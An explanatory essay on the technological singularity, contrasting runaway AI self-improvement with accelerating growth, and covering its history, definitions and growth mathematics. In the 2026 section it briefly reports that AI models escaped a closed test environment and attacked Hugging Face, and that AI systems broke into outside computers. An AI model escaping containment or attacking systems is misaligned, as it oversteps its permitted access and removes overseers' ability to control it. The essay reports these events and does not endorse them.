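# Two Meanings of the Technological Singularity: Runaway AI Self-Improvement and Accelerating Growth in Science, Resources and Energy

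## Where the word comes from and the two things it now means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes so fast, or machines become so capable, that past experience is no longer a guide to human life. Writers on technology borrowed the word from mathematics and physics. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* explains that a singularity in physics is a point where gravity is so strong that the equations describing space and time no longer make sense, much like dividing by zero. The technological term is a metaphor for that breakdown, and hardly anyone who uses it expects a real quantity to reach infinity.

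"Technological singularity" now refers to two different events. In one, artificial intelligence (AI) improves itself too fast for humans to follow. In the other, scientific discovery and the capture of materials and energy speed up far beyond anything in the historical record. The two could happen together, and people who write about one often assume the other. No canonical text presents these two definitions together. Each groups several older definitions, some of which fit neither group well.

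### The word in 2026

Several heads of AI companies used the word publicly in 2026, in different senses. On Saturday 31 January, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, wrote on X that the world was seeing "just the very early stages of the singularity". He was reacting to Moltbook, a website where AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) post messages to one another. In his next sentence, he wrote that humanity was using "much less than a billionth of the power of our Sun". Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, reported both statements. Musk treated a chat forum for bots as the sign that a singularity had begun and energy use as the measure of how far it had to go, although the two belong to different events.

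By the summer, Musk's description of the Singularity no longer mentioned the Sun. On 22 July he wrote, "We are in the Singularity." According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he cited as evidence that AI systems had broken into outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics.

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, was more careful and placed the singularity ahead of us. He closed Google's developer conference on 19 May with the line "We're at the foothills of the singularity." He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he and his colleagues had debated the ending beforehand. In a conversation at Stanford, reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he repeated the image and said that in ten years people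 would recognise this period as the foothills. He also said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work, would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and happen ten times faster. That claim is about the economy and history, and it would make sense even if people understood every machine involved.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity" in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July. The remark spread because OpenAI had disclosed a few days earlier that its models had escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that he also described an exponential curve with no identifiable tipping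 point. He had argued something similar in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, pointed out a problem with this view: if the change begins while people remain in charge and daily life looks normal, any new AI capability can be taken as another sign that it has begun. This makes the claim very hard to argue against, because it doesn't depend on any particular event happening.

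Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's claim, and Shivam's *AI singularity explained* relays their answers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, did not believe that the threshold had been met and doubted that Altman believed it either. He noted that a month earlier Altman had named March 2028 as the date by which AI might carry out a "significant fraction" of the company's research. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville also disagreed, saying, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman and cited the Hugging Face attack as proof that AI was already beyond human control.

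The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only "first stirrings", in part because current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. He also doubted that anyone would notice the crossing. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* relays a comparison to a person falling into a black hole, who glides past the point of no return while "everything still seems the same as before".

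Russell's answer is the most useful of these because it names something an outsider could measure, the share of AI research that AI does. But it only addresses the claim that AI is improving itself, not claims about energy or economic growth, and Altman had not said which he meant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected mainly to this lack of a definition. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he wrote that as far as he knew none of the executives had defined the word, so he tried several definitions himself. He argued that technology has not grown beyond human control, since people can still switch it off, that humans have not merged with computers, that the future has not become impossible to foresee, and that the "age of abundance" Musk has promised has not come. Marcus is the only critic here who looked for anything like an economic transformation, and he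 gave it one sentence.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use is reported second-hand, in a 1958 tribute by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam to John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. The pace seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Sandberg reprints the passage in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. It doesn't mention thinking machines; as Ulam remembered it, von Neumann was talking about technology in general.

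I. J. Good, a British statistician, introduced machines to the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpassed every human at every intellectual task, including designing machines, and reasoned that it would set off an "intelligence explosion". The machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Shivam, like many journalists, says that Good described the singularity, though Good himself called the event an intelligence explosion.

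The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied Ulam's word to Good's mechanism. In a 1993 essay, he forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a deadline that passed about three years ago, and argued that people would have to discard their old models of the world once such minds existed. He emphasized what people would no longer be able to foresee. Yudkowsky (2007) and Sandberg both credit Vinge with coining the term, but Ulam had used it in print 35 years before that essay, so it is fairer to say that Vinge turned a passing phrase into a name. Sandberg remarks that even this founding essay uses the term with several meanings.

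Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, brought the term to a general public with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and humans and computers to merge around 2045. He got those dates by extrapolating trends, based on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that each stage of technology supplies better tools for building the next. Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean the merger, as Ma points out, whereas the people frightened by Moltbook were thinking of machines taking over. Within half a century, the word had come to mean the acceleration of all technology, machines that build better machines, a future nobody can foresee, and a union of people with computers.

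### Three attempts to sort the meanings

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and an early advocate of research into its dangers, criticized the mixing of different meanings of the word. He called the result "Singularity paste" and separated it into three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The core claim of the Accelerating Change school, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, is that people intuitively underestimate future change. They expect about as much change ahead of them as they have already seen, which is too little because technological change feeds on itself. The school's strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive.

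The Event Horizon school comes from Vinge, who argues that human brains have produced all progress so far, so once technology improves on them, the future will be different in kind from the past and stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version of this view, the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, because predicting a smarter mind requires being as smart as it is. Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict its next move would have to play chess at its level.

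Yudkowsky put Good and himself in the Intelligence Explosion school. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop in which smarter minds make minds smarter still. In the strong version of the claim, this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, the process accelerates and produces minds far beyond the human level before it reaches physical limits.

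His best observation is that the three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. If technology feeds on itself, tools that improve on human intelligence should arrive sooner than intuition suggests, the greater intelligence can then build still better tools, and the resulting world would be strange. But suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099. The forecast contradicts the strong Event Horizon, which rules out predictions about a world run by superior minds. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion, because progress should leave the old curve once the inventors think at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. A person therefore has to choose among the strong versions, and the choice depends on what happens to the curve when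 AI becomes the inventor.

Yudkowsky also said that any further definition should come with premises and consequences. He rejected one by that standard from the Extropians, an early movement of technological optimists, who had defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows. He asked why that moment would matter and what would follow from it.

Sandberg, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed nine meanings, with their proponents. He thought the biggest clusters largely matched Yudkowsky's three, and he added distinctions that apply across the whole list. A singularity might be local, with one machine or small group pulling ahead, or global, with the entire economy moving. It might happen at the speed of computers or of history. Writers also disagree about whether the important thing is a single moment or a long trend. He worried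 that the word "singularity" had led critics to assume that the idea requires some quantity to become infinite, and so to dismiss it as physically impossible. He also complained that authors conflate developments that "likely (but not necessarily) occur in parallel".

Amnon Eden and co-authors, introducing the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, looked for components instead of schools and found three: acceleration, discontinuity (a break with what went before) and superintelligence (minds greater than human ones). These can combine in different ways. Von Neumann's remark has acceleration and discontinuity but no superintelligence, while Good's intelligence explosion has all three.

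### The two senses stated exactly

In the **self-improvement sense**, the singularity is the point at which AI improves itself so fast that humans can no longer follow it. This definition requires both a cause and an effect. The cause is AI's own work, so fast progress that came only from hiring more engineers and buying more chips would not count. The effect is that people lose track, so the point would not have arrived if AI did all the research but slowly enough for human scientists to read and check each step. The cause comes from Good's account, and most of the effect comes from Vinge's.

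In the **growth sense**, the singularity is a period in which scientific discovery and the capture of resources and energy accelerate far beyond past rates. Unlike the other sense, it describes a period rather than a point in time, and the comparison is with history rather than with human understanding. It doesn't matter who or what makes the discoveries. Kurzweil belongs here because he extends curves of technological progress. So do the growth theorists, economists who model how new knowledge raises output and how output in turn funds new knowledge. They usually study output or population, and Musk's line about the Sun adds energy and raw materials.

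Both definitions pass Yudkowsky's test, since each involves a mechanism and consequences. Each also contains a vague term. "Follow" could mean understanding how a new system works or just keeping up with the news about it, and "far beyond" needs a number before anyone can say whether a given growth rate qualifies.

Four further terms come up wherever people argue about the self-improvement sense, and they mark different distances along one road.

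*AI research automation* is the use of AI to do some or all of the work that human researchers would otherwise do in developing AI, such as writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), AI had begun to automate parts of the research in August 2026, but people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

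*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the work of making better AI, which then does that work better, however much of it humans still do. Sources define the term differently. Axios uses the full version of the term only for AI that repeatedly helps to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance, and reports that the industry has not reached that point. Shivam treats it as something a system either does or doesn't do. In his 2025 essay, Altman describes a "larval version", which he distinguishes from an AI that rewrites its own code with no human involved. A definition that allows for degrees fits the facts better, since a laboratory where AI does half the work is already partly using AI to improve AI.

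An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement strong enough to make AI capability rise at an escalating rate. Recursive self-improvement doesn't guarantee an explosion, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and progress could slow even as AI kept improving AI. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that discussion of AI safety in San Francisco is almost entirely about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI development to prevent an explosion. The post describes an explosion as AI becoming "godlike nearly instantaneously" past some threshold. That is Yudkowsky's strong claim, but capability could rise at an escalating rate and still take much longer to reach that level.

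*Compute* is the amount of computer processing available for training and running AI. Training is the long calculation that produces a model from data, and running a model means using it. More compute allows larger models, more experiments and more copies of an AI researcher working at once. It also connects the two meanings of the singularity, because supplying it requires making chips, constructing buildings and generating electricity.

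Sandberg's nine meanings give a fair trial of the grouping:

| Meaning on Sandberg's list | What it claims | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Growth sense |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more technology | Growth sense; the self-improvement sense if the technology is AI |
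| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter in a strong feedback loop | Self-improvement sense |
| Emergence of superintelligence | A mind smarter than any human comes into being | Borderline: no claim about speed or about who builds it |
| Prediction horizon | Fast change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to foresee | Self-improvement sense if AI is the cause; otherwise borderline |
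| Phase transition | Life shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance with AI succeeding humanity | Neither |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings growing rewards and growing instability, then a crisis | Growth sense until the crisis |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where it stops speeding up | The end of the growth sense |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite within a finite time | Neither, as a forecast; it is a feature of some mathematical models |

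Only two rows in the table fit neatly under one sense, and individual thinkers are also hard to classify. Vinge's school allows that people whose brains are boosted by computer implants could leave everyone else behind without any AI improving itself. Kurzweil's curves put him with the growth theorists, but neither definition mentions his merger of humans and machines. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, which neither sense requires.

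Altman is the hardest to place. The self-improvement he describes is larval and still under human control, so it falls short of the self-improvement sense. But in the same essay he forecast AI with new scientific insights by 2026 and robots commonly working in the physical world by 2027. Those forecasts concern discovery and physical labour, on which the growth sense depends.

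## Exponential growth, faster growth and growth to infinity

Altman's description of an exponential curve without a tipping point is mathematically sound. A quantity grows exponentially when its increase is proportional to its present size, so it gains the same percentage every year and no year on the curve is special. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical about the singularity, gives examples in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first of four posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). A bank account that pays 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23. Computers doubled in speed and capacity every 18 months for roughly half a century, which makes 33 doublings and a gain of about ten billion times. These quantities grow at very different speeds, but each has a constant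 *doubling time*, the time it takes to double.

People who call progress "exponentially accelerating" may mean only that it grows exponentially. Exponential growth does accelerate in absolute terms, because each year's gain is bigger than the last. An economy of 100 units that grows by 3% a year adds 3 units in the first year and about 6 units a year once it has doubled. But the percentage growth rate stays constant, and the quantity is finite at every date.

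Other people mean that the percentage growth rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Kurzweil is one of them. Sandberg describes a second level of his law of accelerating returns, at which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Taken literally, the word "singularity" suggests something stronger, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date.

### One equation, several kinds of growth

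Many models of either singularity start from the same equation:

rate of change of A = k × Aᵖ

Here A is whatever is growing, such as AI capability, economic output or the stock of knowledge. The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent p determines how strongly A's rate of change depends on its size. If p is 1, doubling A doubles its rate of change, and growth is exponential. If p is more than 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate, which economists call increasing returns. If p is less than 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), covers these cases in detail. It uses r for the exponent, but other writers on AI research use r for a different number, the returns to research effort.

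Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year. A then starts growing at 10% a year, whatever the exponent. With p = 1, the growth rate stays at 10%, so A doubles every 6.9 years and reaches about 2.7 after ten years. With p = 2, the growth rate rises in proportion to A, so it is 20% a year when A reaches 2 and 80% a year when A reaches 8. A first doubles after 5 years, then after another 2.5, then after another 1.25, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. These times add up to exactly 10 years, so A doubles infinitely many times and becomes infinite at year ten. Mathematicians call this a *finite-time singularity*, and the curve that approaches it in this way is a hyperbola.

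| Exponent p | Kind of growth | A after ten years | Doubling time | When A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than a straight line | 1.7 | Lengthens | Never |
| 0 | Straight line | 2 | Lengthens | Never |
| ½ | Quadratic | 2.25 | Lengthens | Never |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.7 | Constant, 6.9 years | Never |
| 1.1 | Hyperbolic | 2.9 | Starts at 6.7 years; each is 7% shorter than the last | Year 100 |
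| 2 | Hyperbolic | Infinite | Starts at 5 years; each is half the last | Year 10 |
| 3 | Hyperbolic | Already infinite | Starts at 3.75 years; each is a quarter of the last | Year 5 |

If A starts at 1 and the exponent p is above 1, A reaches infinity at time 1/((p − 1)k). With k = 0.1 per year, an exponent of 1.01 puts the singularity a thousand years away, and an exponent of 2 puts it ten years away. When p = 1, A grows exponentially and never reaches infinity, but the curves are hard to tell apart at the beginning. After one year, A is 1.105 with p = 1 and 1.111 with p = 2.

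Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, applies the equation to AI. As long as humans do the engineering, their intelligence is a constant and AI improves exponentially. When AI becomes as capable as its engineers, it replaces them. From then on, A appears in the equation twice, as the thing being improved and as the engineer, which raises the exponent from 1 to 2. Kendiukhov used processor speed, doubling every 18 months, as a crude measure of AI and assumed that human intelligence was 100 times AI's level. In the model, AI then takes about ten years to match people and a little over two more to reach infinity.

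He offers those dates as an illustration. They depend little on the guess about people, since a tenfold error in the gap moves the singularity by less than five years. But they depend heavily on the exponent, because as it falls towards 1, the wait after AI catches up grows without limit. Kendiukhov admits that the exponential stage cannot be used to predict what will follow it.

### Growth explosions in economics

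Aghion, Jones and Jones name two of these possibilities in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a Type I growth explosion, growth rates rise without bound but remain finite at every moment. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They read Vinge as expecting Type II and Kurzweil, with his date of 2045, as expecting Type I. A forecast that "the singularity will come in 2045" could therefore refer to the year when growth shifts to a faster rate or the year when a curve goes to infinity.

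Their simplest route to Type I is to fully automate the production of goods. Once machines do every task, output is proportional to the stock of machines, and people can invest part of that output in more machines. The growth rate is then the rate of technical progress, plus the share of output invested times the productivity of the machines, minus wear and tear. If technical progress is 2% a year, investment initially adds another 5%, and wear is ignored, output grows by 7% a year. After 35 years, productivity has doubled, so investment adds 10% and output grows by 12%. After another 35 years, output grows by 22%. The growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite in every year.

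Automating research is more explosive. New ideas then arrive faster as the stocks of machines and existing ideas grow, and better ideas make the machines multiply faster. The combined effect is like an exponent above 1, so the model ends in a Type II explosion. Aghion and colleagues also argue that automating a large part of the tasks is enough in some economies. In a note on his own copy, Charles Jones concedes that the last step of the published proof is wrong and credits the economist Philip Trammell with a correct one.

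*Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek, includes a milder outcome, a permanent increase in the growth rate. The Industrial Revolution brought such an increase, raising global growth from near zero to over 2% a year. If AI raised growth from 3% to 30% a year and it stayed there, the economy would double about every two and a half years. That would surely count as growth "far beyond past rates", but growth after the increase would be exponential, so neither type of explosion would have occurred.

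### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation with Aᵖ, growth is faster than exponential when p is greater than 1, and it then always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is specific to powers of A, and that other equations allow growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

*Super-exponential* growth is growth that eventually overtakes every exponential, because its percentage rate rises without bound. To find out whether it also reaches infinity, Ord cuts the climb into tiny gains. The time each gain takes is its size divided by the speed of growth at that height. If f(A) is the rate of change when the quantity stands at A, the time for the whole climb is

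t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting value of A up to infinity.

If that sum is finite, there is a singularity at time t*. For p = 2 and k = 0.1, the sum is ten years, as before.

If the rate of change is kA log A instead of a power of A, with the same k of 0.1 and a start at A = 2, the first doubling takes 6.9 years, the next 4.1, then 2.9, then 2.2. The hundredth takes about five weeks. The doubling time approaches zero, as it does with p = 2, but so slowly that the total time taken by the doublings grows without limit, just as the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … eventually exceeds any number. A therefore remains finite at all times. Its logarithm grows exponentially, so A itself is "doubly exponential".

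Ord suggests how something real could grow like this. Let A be the number of AI researchers working on AI. If each becomes slightly more productive as the population grows, in proportion to log A, their combined effect is proportional to A log A. Kurzweil had already used this reasoning for computer networks. Doubling the number of users doubles the number of people the network serves, but makes it only a little more valuable to each. He liked the result partly because it avoided infinity, which he thought was hardly possible in a finite world. Ord admits that only a narrow range of assumptions produces this kind of growth. Squaring the logarithm is enough to bring the singularity back, and if ideas became harder to find, growth could slow to exponential or below.

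### Why the length of the loop matters

The zone becomes much wider once the model includes the time that feedback takes. The equations so far treat growth as continuous, with every tiny improvement immediately speeding up the next, but real feedback happens in steps. In Ord's example, a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, and the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. When AI helps to build better AI, a step may last months or years, because someone has to design and train the next model before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of one step the *generation time*, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

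A loop with a fixed generation time can't reach infinity by any given date, because it has completed only a finite number of cycles and each has added a finite amount. Suppose the improvements in the earlier example with p = 2 arrive once a year instead of continuously. At year ten, when the continuous version becomes infinite, A is only 6.1. It is about 20 at year twelve and more than 16,000 at year fifteen. This growth is still explosive, but A is finite at every date. The same holds if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum, even one as short as a second.

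For an infinite value at a finite date, the trips have to become shorter and shorter. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Growth in steps has a singularity if and only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord names this the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone completes infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- A grows beyond every limit as the number of trips increases. He calls this the *boundlessness condition*.

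To prove this, note that infinitely many trips are finished by some date under the Zeno condition, and boundlessness means that A has passed every finite level by then. Both conditions are needed, because A is still finite at every date if only finitely many trips are finished before it, and without boundlessness A stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many trips.

A toy model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, meets both conditions. It comes from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), and Ord retells it in its simplest form. Suppose AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and run on those computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. After four years the speed is infinite.

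Solomonoff's formal version, which Sandberg reproduces, also includes spending. Computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years, and the doubling time shortens as the community of human and artificial researchers grows. At his standard level of spending on AI, growth reaches infinity, the singularity, in under five years. Spending less delays the singularity in this model but never prevents it. With a tenth of the money it comes in about eleven years, and with a hundredth it takes between twenty-one and twenty-two.

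Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, applies the same halving series to gains in intelligence, where Solomonoff applied it to waiting times, and reaches the opposite conclusion. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) describes a case in which every generation of AI improves on the last, but each gain is half the size of the previous one. The system can improve itself infinitely often and never exceed double its original intelligence. By Ord's theorem, Walsh's AI has no singularity even if its generations become infinitely short, because it fails the boundlessness condition.

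The size of the gains matters far less than one would expect, as long as they don't shrink as fast as Walsh's. Ord compares two loops. In the first, each trip multiplies A by 2^A, and the nth trip takes time proportional to 1/n. There is no singularity, because the sum of these times, 1 + ½ + ⅓ and so on, is infinite. In the second, the nth trip adds only 1/n to A, but the generation time falls slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01. That loop reaches infinity in a finite time. A curve becomes vertical when its rise divided by its run becomes infinite. No single step has an infinite rise, so the run has to go to zero.

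Doubling time cannot replace generation time here, because it depends on both how long each trip around the loop takes and how much that trip increases A. A loop that takes one second and doubles A has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. In the example with one improvement a year, the doubling time also falls towards zero, but A always remains finite.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time of AI research arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign its own scaffold, the software around the model that lets it use tools and keep notes, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and Ord expects such gains to run out soon if nothing else changes. A better training method takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. He therefore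 pictures an explosion in stages. Capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research, then super-exponentially while AI shortens the generation time, then exponentially again at machine speed once that time can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

This argument depends on the theorem and on an engineering judgement about how short the shortest useful loop is, which can't be derived from the mathematics. If that loop took an hour, growth would still be finite but too fast for humans to supervise.

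### Why measurements can't settle it

Suppose a laboratory finds that an important score grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Ord points out that if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, growth would be super-exponential but never infinite. The three results still look like the approach to a singularity, and under the equation with Aᵖ any lasting super-exponential growth would lead to one.

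Whether any curve reaches infinity depends on its entire future, and a measurement covers only a stretch of its past. Two AI programmes could both follow the p = 2 curve exactly until A reaches 1,000, after which one stays on the curve and the other slips back to exponential growth. No measurement taken below 1,000 could distinguish them. Slow progress now doesn't rule out an explosion later, either. Ord still counts increasing returns over the observed range as limited evidence for an explosion, and diminishing returns as limited evidence against one. The evidence is even weaker near the borderlines, because a tiny difference in the exponent changes the outcome completely and the available measurements of AI capability are rough. He would rather see AI companies track their generation times, and suggests that governments might require them to report the figures.

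### Growth in what units?

The shape of the growth also depends on what A measures. If a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. Walsh raises this as an objection to predictions of exponential growth in intelligence, because the same growth would be linear if intelligence were measured by its logarithm.

In the second post of his Princeton CITP series, Felten plotted the strength of chess programs from the 1980s onwards in Elo points, the standard rating for chess players. The line was almost straight for more than thirty years, while computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially. He concluded that exponential inputs can yield linear progress. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) reports some readers' objection that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality.

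They had a point, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. A player who leads by 100 points should win about 64% of the time, or odds of roughly 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. So chess programs that improved linearly in points improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord doubts there is a fact of the matter about which description is right, and the same problem affects any overall score for AI, since there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

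Power is measured in watts, or joules per second, and two power stations of one gigawatt each deliver two gigawatts together, so everyone agrees on what it means for power use to double. Nobody knows how to add up the intelligence of two AI systems in that way. The growth sense of the singularity is therefore easier to check against the facts, at least for energy and raw materials. Scientific discovery, which is also part of that sense, lacks a natural unit, just as intelligence does.

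Ord found that if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does too, at the same date, so there is a singularity whichever of the two one measures. But the logarithm of a quantity that grows faster than exponentially may well grow more slowly than an exponential. This is awkward for forecasters, because the acceleration they expect can disappear if someone measures the logarithm instead.

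Even a literal infinity can be harmless if the measure is badly chosen. Engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures, the average time it runs before something goes wrong. An AI that gets 90% of its tasks right fails once in 10 tasks. At 99% it fails once in 100, and at 99.9% once in 1,000. If it ever reached 100%, the average number of tasks between failures would be infinite. Ord plots both measures for the same machine, and the number of tasks between failures goes to infinity as the success rate reaches 100%. He compares this with the edge of a black hole, where the original equations had an infinity that physicists later traced to the choice of coordinates.

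He applies the same warning to a popular measure of AI progress, the *time horizon* used by the research organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. If the time horizon went to infinity, the AI would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work that METR tests, for tasks of any length, but it might still be unable to learn from experience or have an original idea.

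### The objection that none of this is a singularity

Felten and Walsh both object to the word "singularity". Felten wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting machine intelligence to eventually improve infinitely fast, and that virtually nothing in nature or human life grows super-exponentially. He added that even super-exponential growth needn't have a singularity, a distinction Ord later examined in detail. Walsh contrasts 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, with 2 to the power t, which is finite at every date. He says many advocates of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth.

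This is correct as a point about words, but Felten's claim about the facts is more doubtful. In a comment under the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that almost every measure of human output has grown super-exponentially over the long run, and that population growth rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He agreed that growth rates couldn't rise forever, but saw it as an open question whether the economy has already hit its limits or can still reach growth of 10% or 100% a year.

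The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen went further than Felten and ruled out infinity by assumption. According to Sandberg, their paper required that any plausible model avoid both infinite knowledge at a finite future date and zero knowledge at a finite past date. An exponent above 1 violates the first condition and an exponent below 1 violates the second, so only exactly exponential growth is allowed. Sandberg objects that a model of something as complicated as knowledge doesn't have to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and physicists treat them as limits of the theory, not as a reason to discard it.

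Ord and Kendiukhov defend finite-time models in the same way. They expect growth to fall below the model's curve before it reaches infinity, and they claim only that the model may fit for a while, as a hyperbola fitted world population until about 1970. Even a short period can include a very large increase in capability. In the earlier example with p = 2, if some physical limit stops all growth when A reaches 1,000, the model is wrong that A becomes infinite at year ten, but it correctly describes the thousandfold increase up to less than four days before then.

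That reply is convincing within its limits, but it removes much of the appeal of the word "singularity". Without the infinity, t* is only a rough date by which something else must take over, and the equation doesn't show what that would be.

AI research doesn't need to follow any of these unusual curves to outpace the people meant to monitor it. Ord ends with the simplest case, in which AI makes research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would then bring as much progress as ten years at the old human pace.

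## The argument that AI could improve itself at an escalating rate

A laboratory that makes its research ten times faster has no guarantee that the research will go on getting faster. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion was the first reason anyone gave for expecting it to. It takes up one paragraph, which Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes in full, and it has four steps:

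1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, until human intelligence was left far behind.

The third step follows from the first two. If the first ultraintelligent machine was the best that people could design, a better designer should also be able to improve on it. The fourth step needs further support. Ord points out that the repetition is only implicit in Good's argument, and the definition doesn't fix how large the second or later improvements will be. Walsh's imaginary AI, whose gains halve with every generation, satisfies the first three steps but never becomes twice as intelligent as it was at the start. Good wrote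 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and most of the later debate is about whether that is certain.

### Chalmers's missing premise

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied a premise for the fourth step, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people design an AI 10% more intelligent than themselves, the thesis implies that it can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and that the successor can do the same. After 25 generations, intelligence has grown almost elevenfold, and after 50, more than a hundredfold. Chalmers had in mind a machine that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

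This is stricter than Good's version because it rules out shrinking gains. But if every generation takes equally long, the result is ordinary exponential growth, with an exponent p of 1. For the percentage growth rate to rise, either the generations have to get shorter or the gains have to be more than proportionate. Chalmers thought the gains probably would be more than proportionate. He gave Alan Turing as evidence, judging him only somewhat better at design than the average person. Yet Turing produced a computer, when the average person, Chalmers thought, would have produced nothing important.

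Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two objections to that example. The first is that it comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it doesn't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. The second is that intelligence is not the same as skill at design, since plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both objections seem right, and one favourable case can't support a thesis about what always happens.

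Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* models the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows as the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort that one more unit of intelligence requires. If design effort rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the rate is proportional to the square of intelligence, so growth is faster than exponential.

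Bostrom defended falling recalcitrance by supposing that the capacity of AI systems had doubled every 18 months while the effort spent on them stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Economists estimate that keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. This growth in effort refutes Bostrom's reason for expecting an exponent of 2, but leaves open whether the exponent is above 1.

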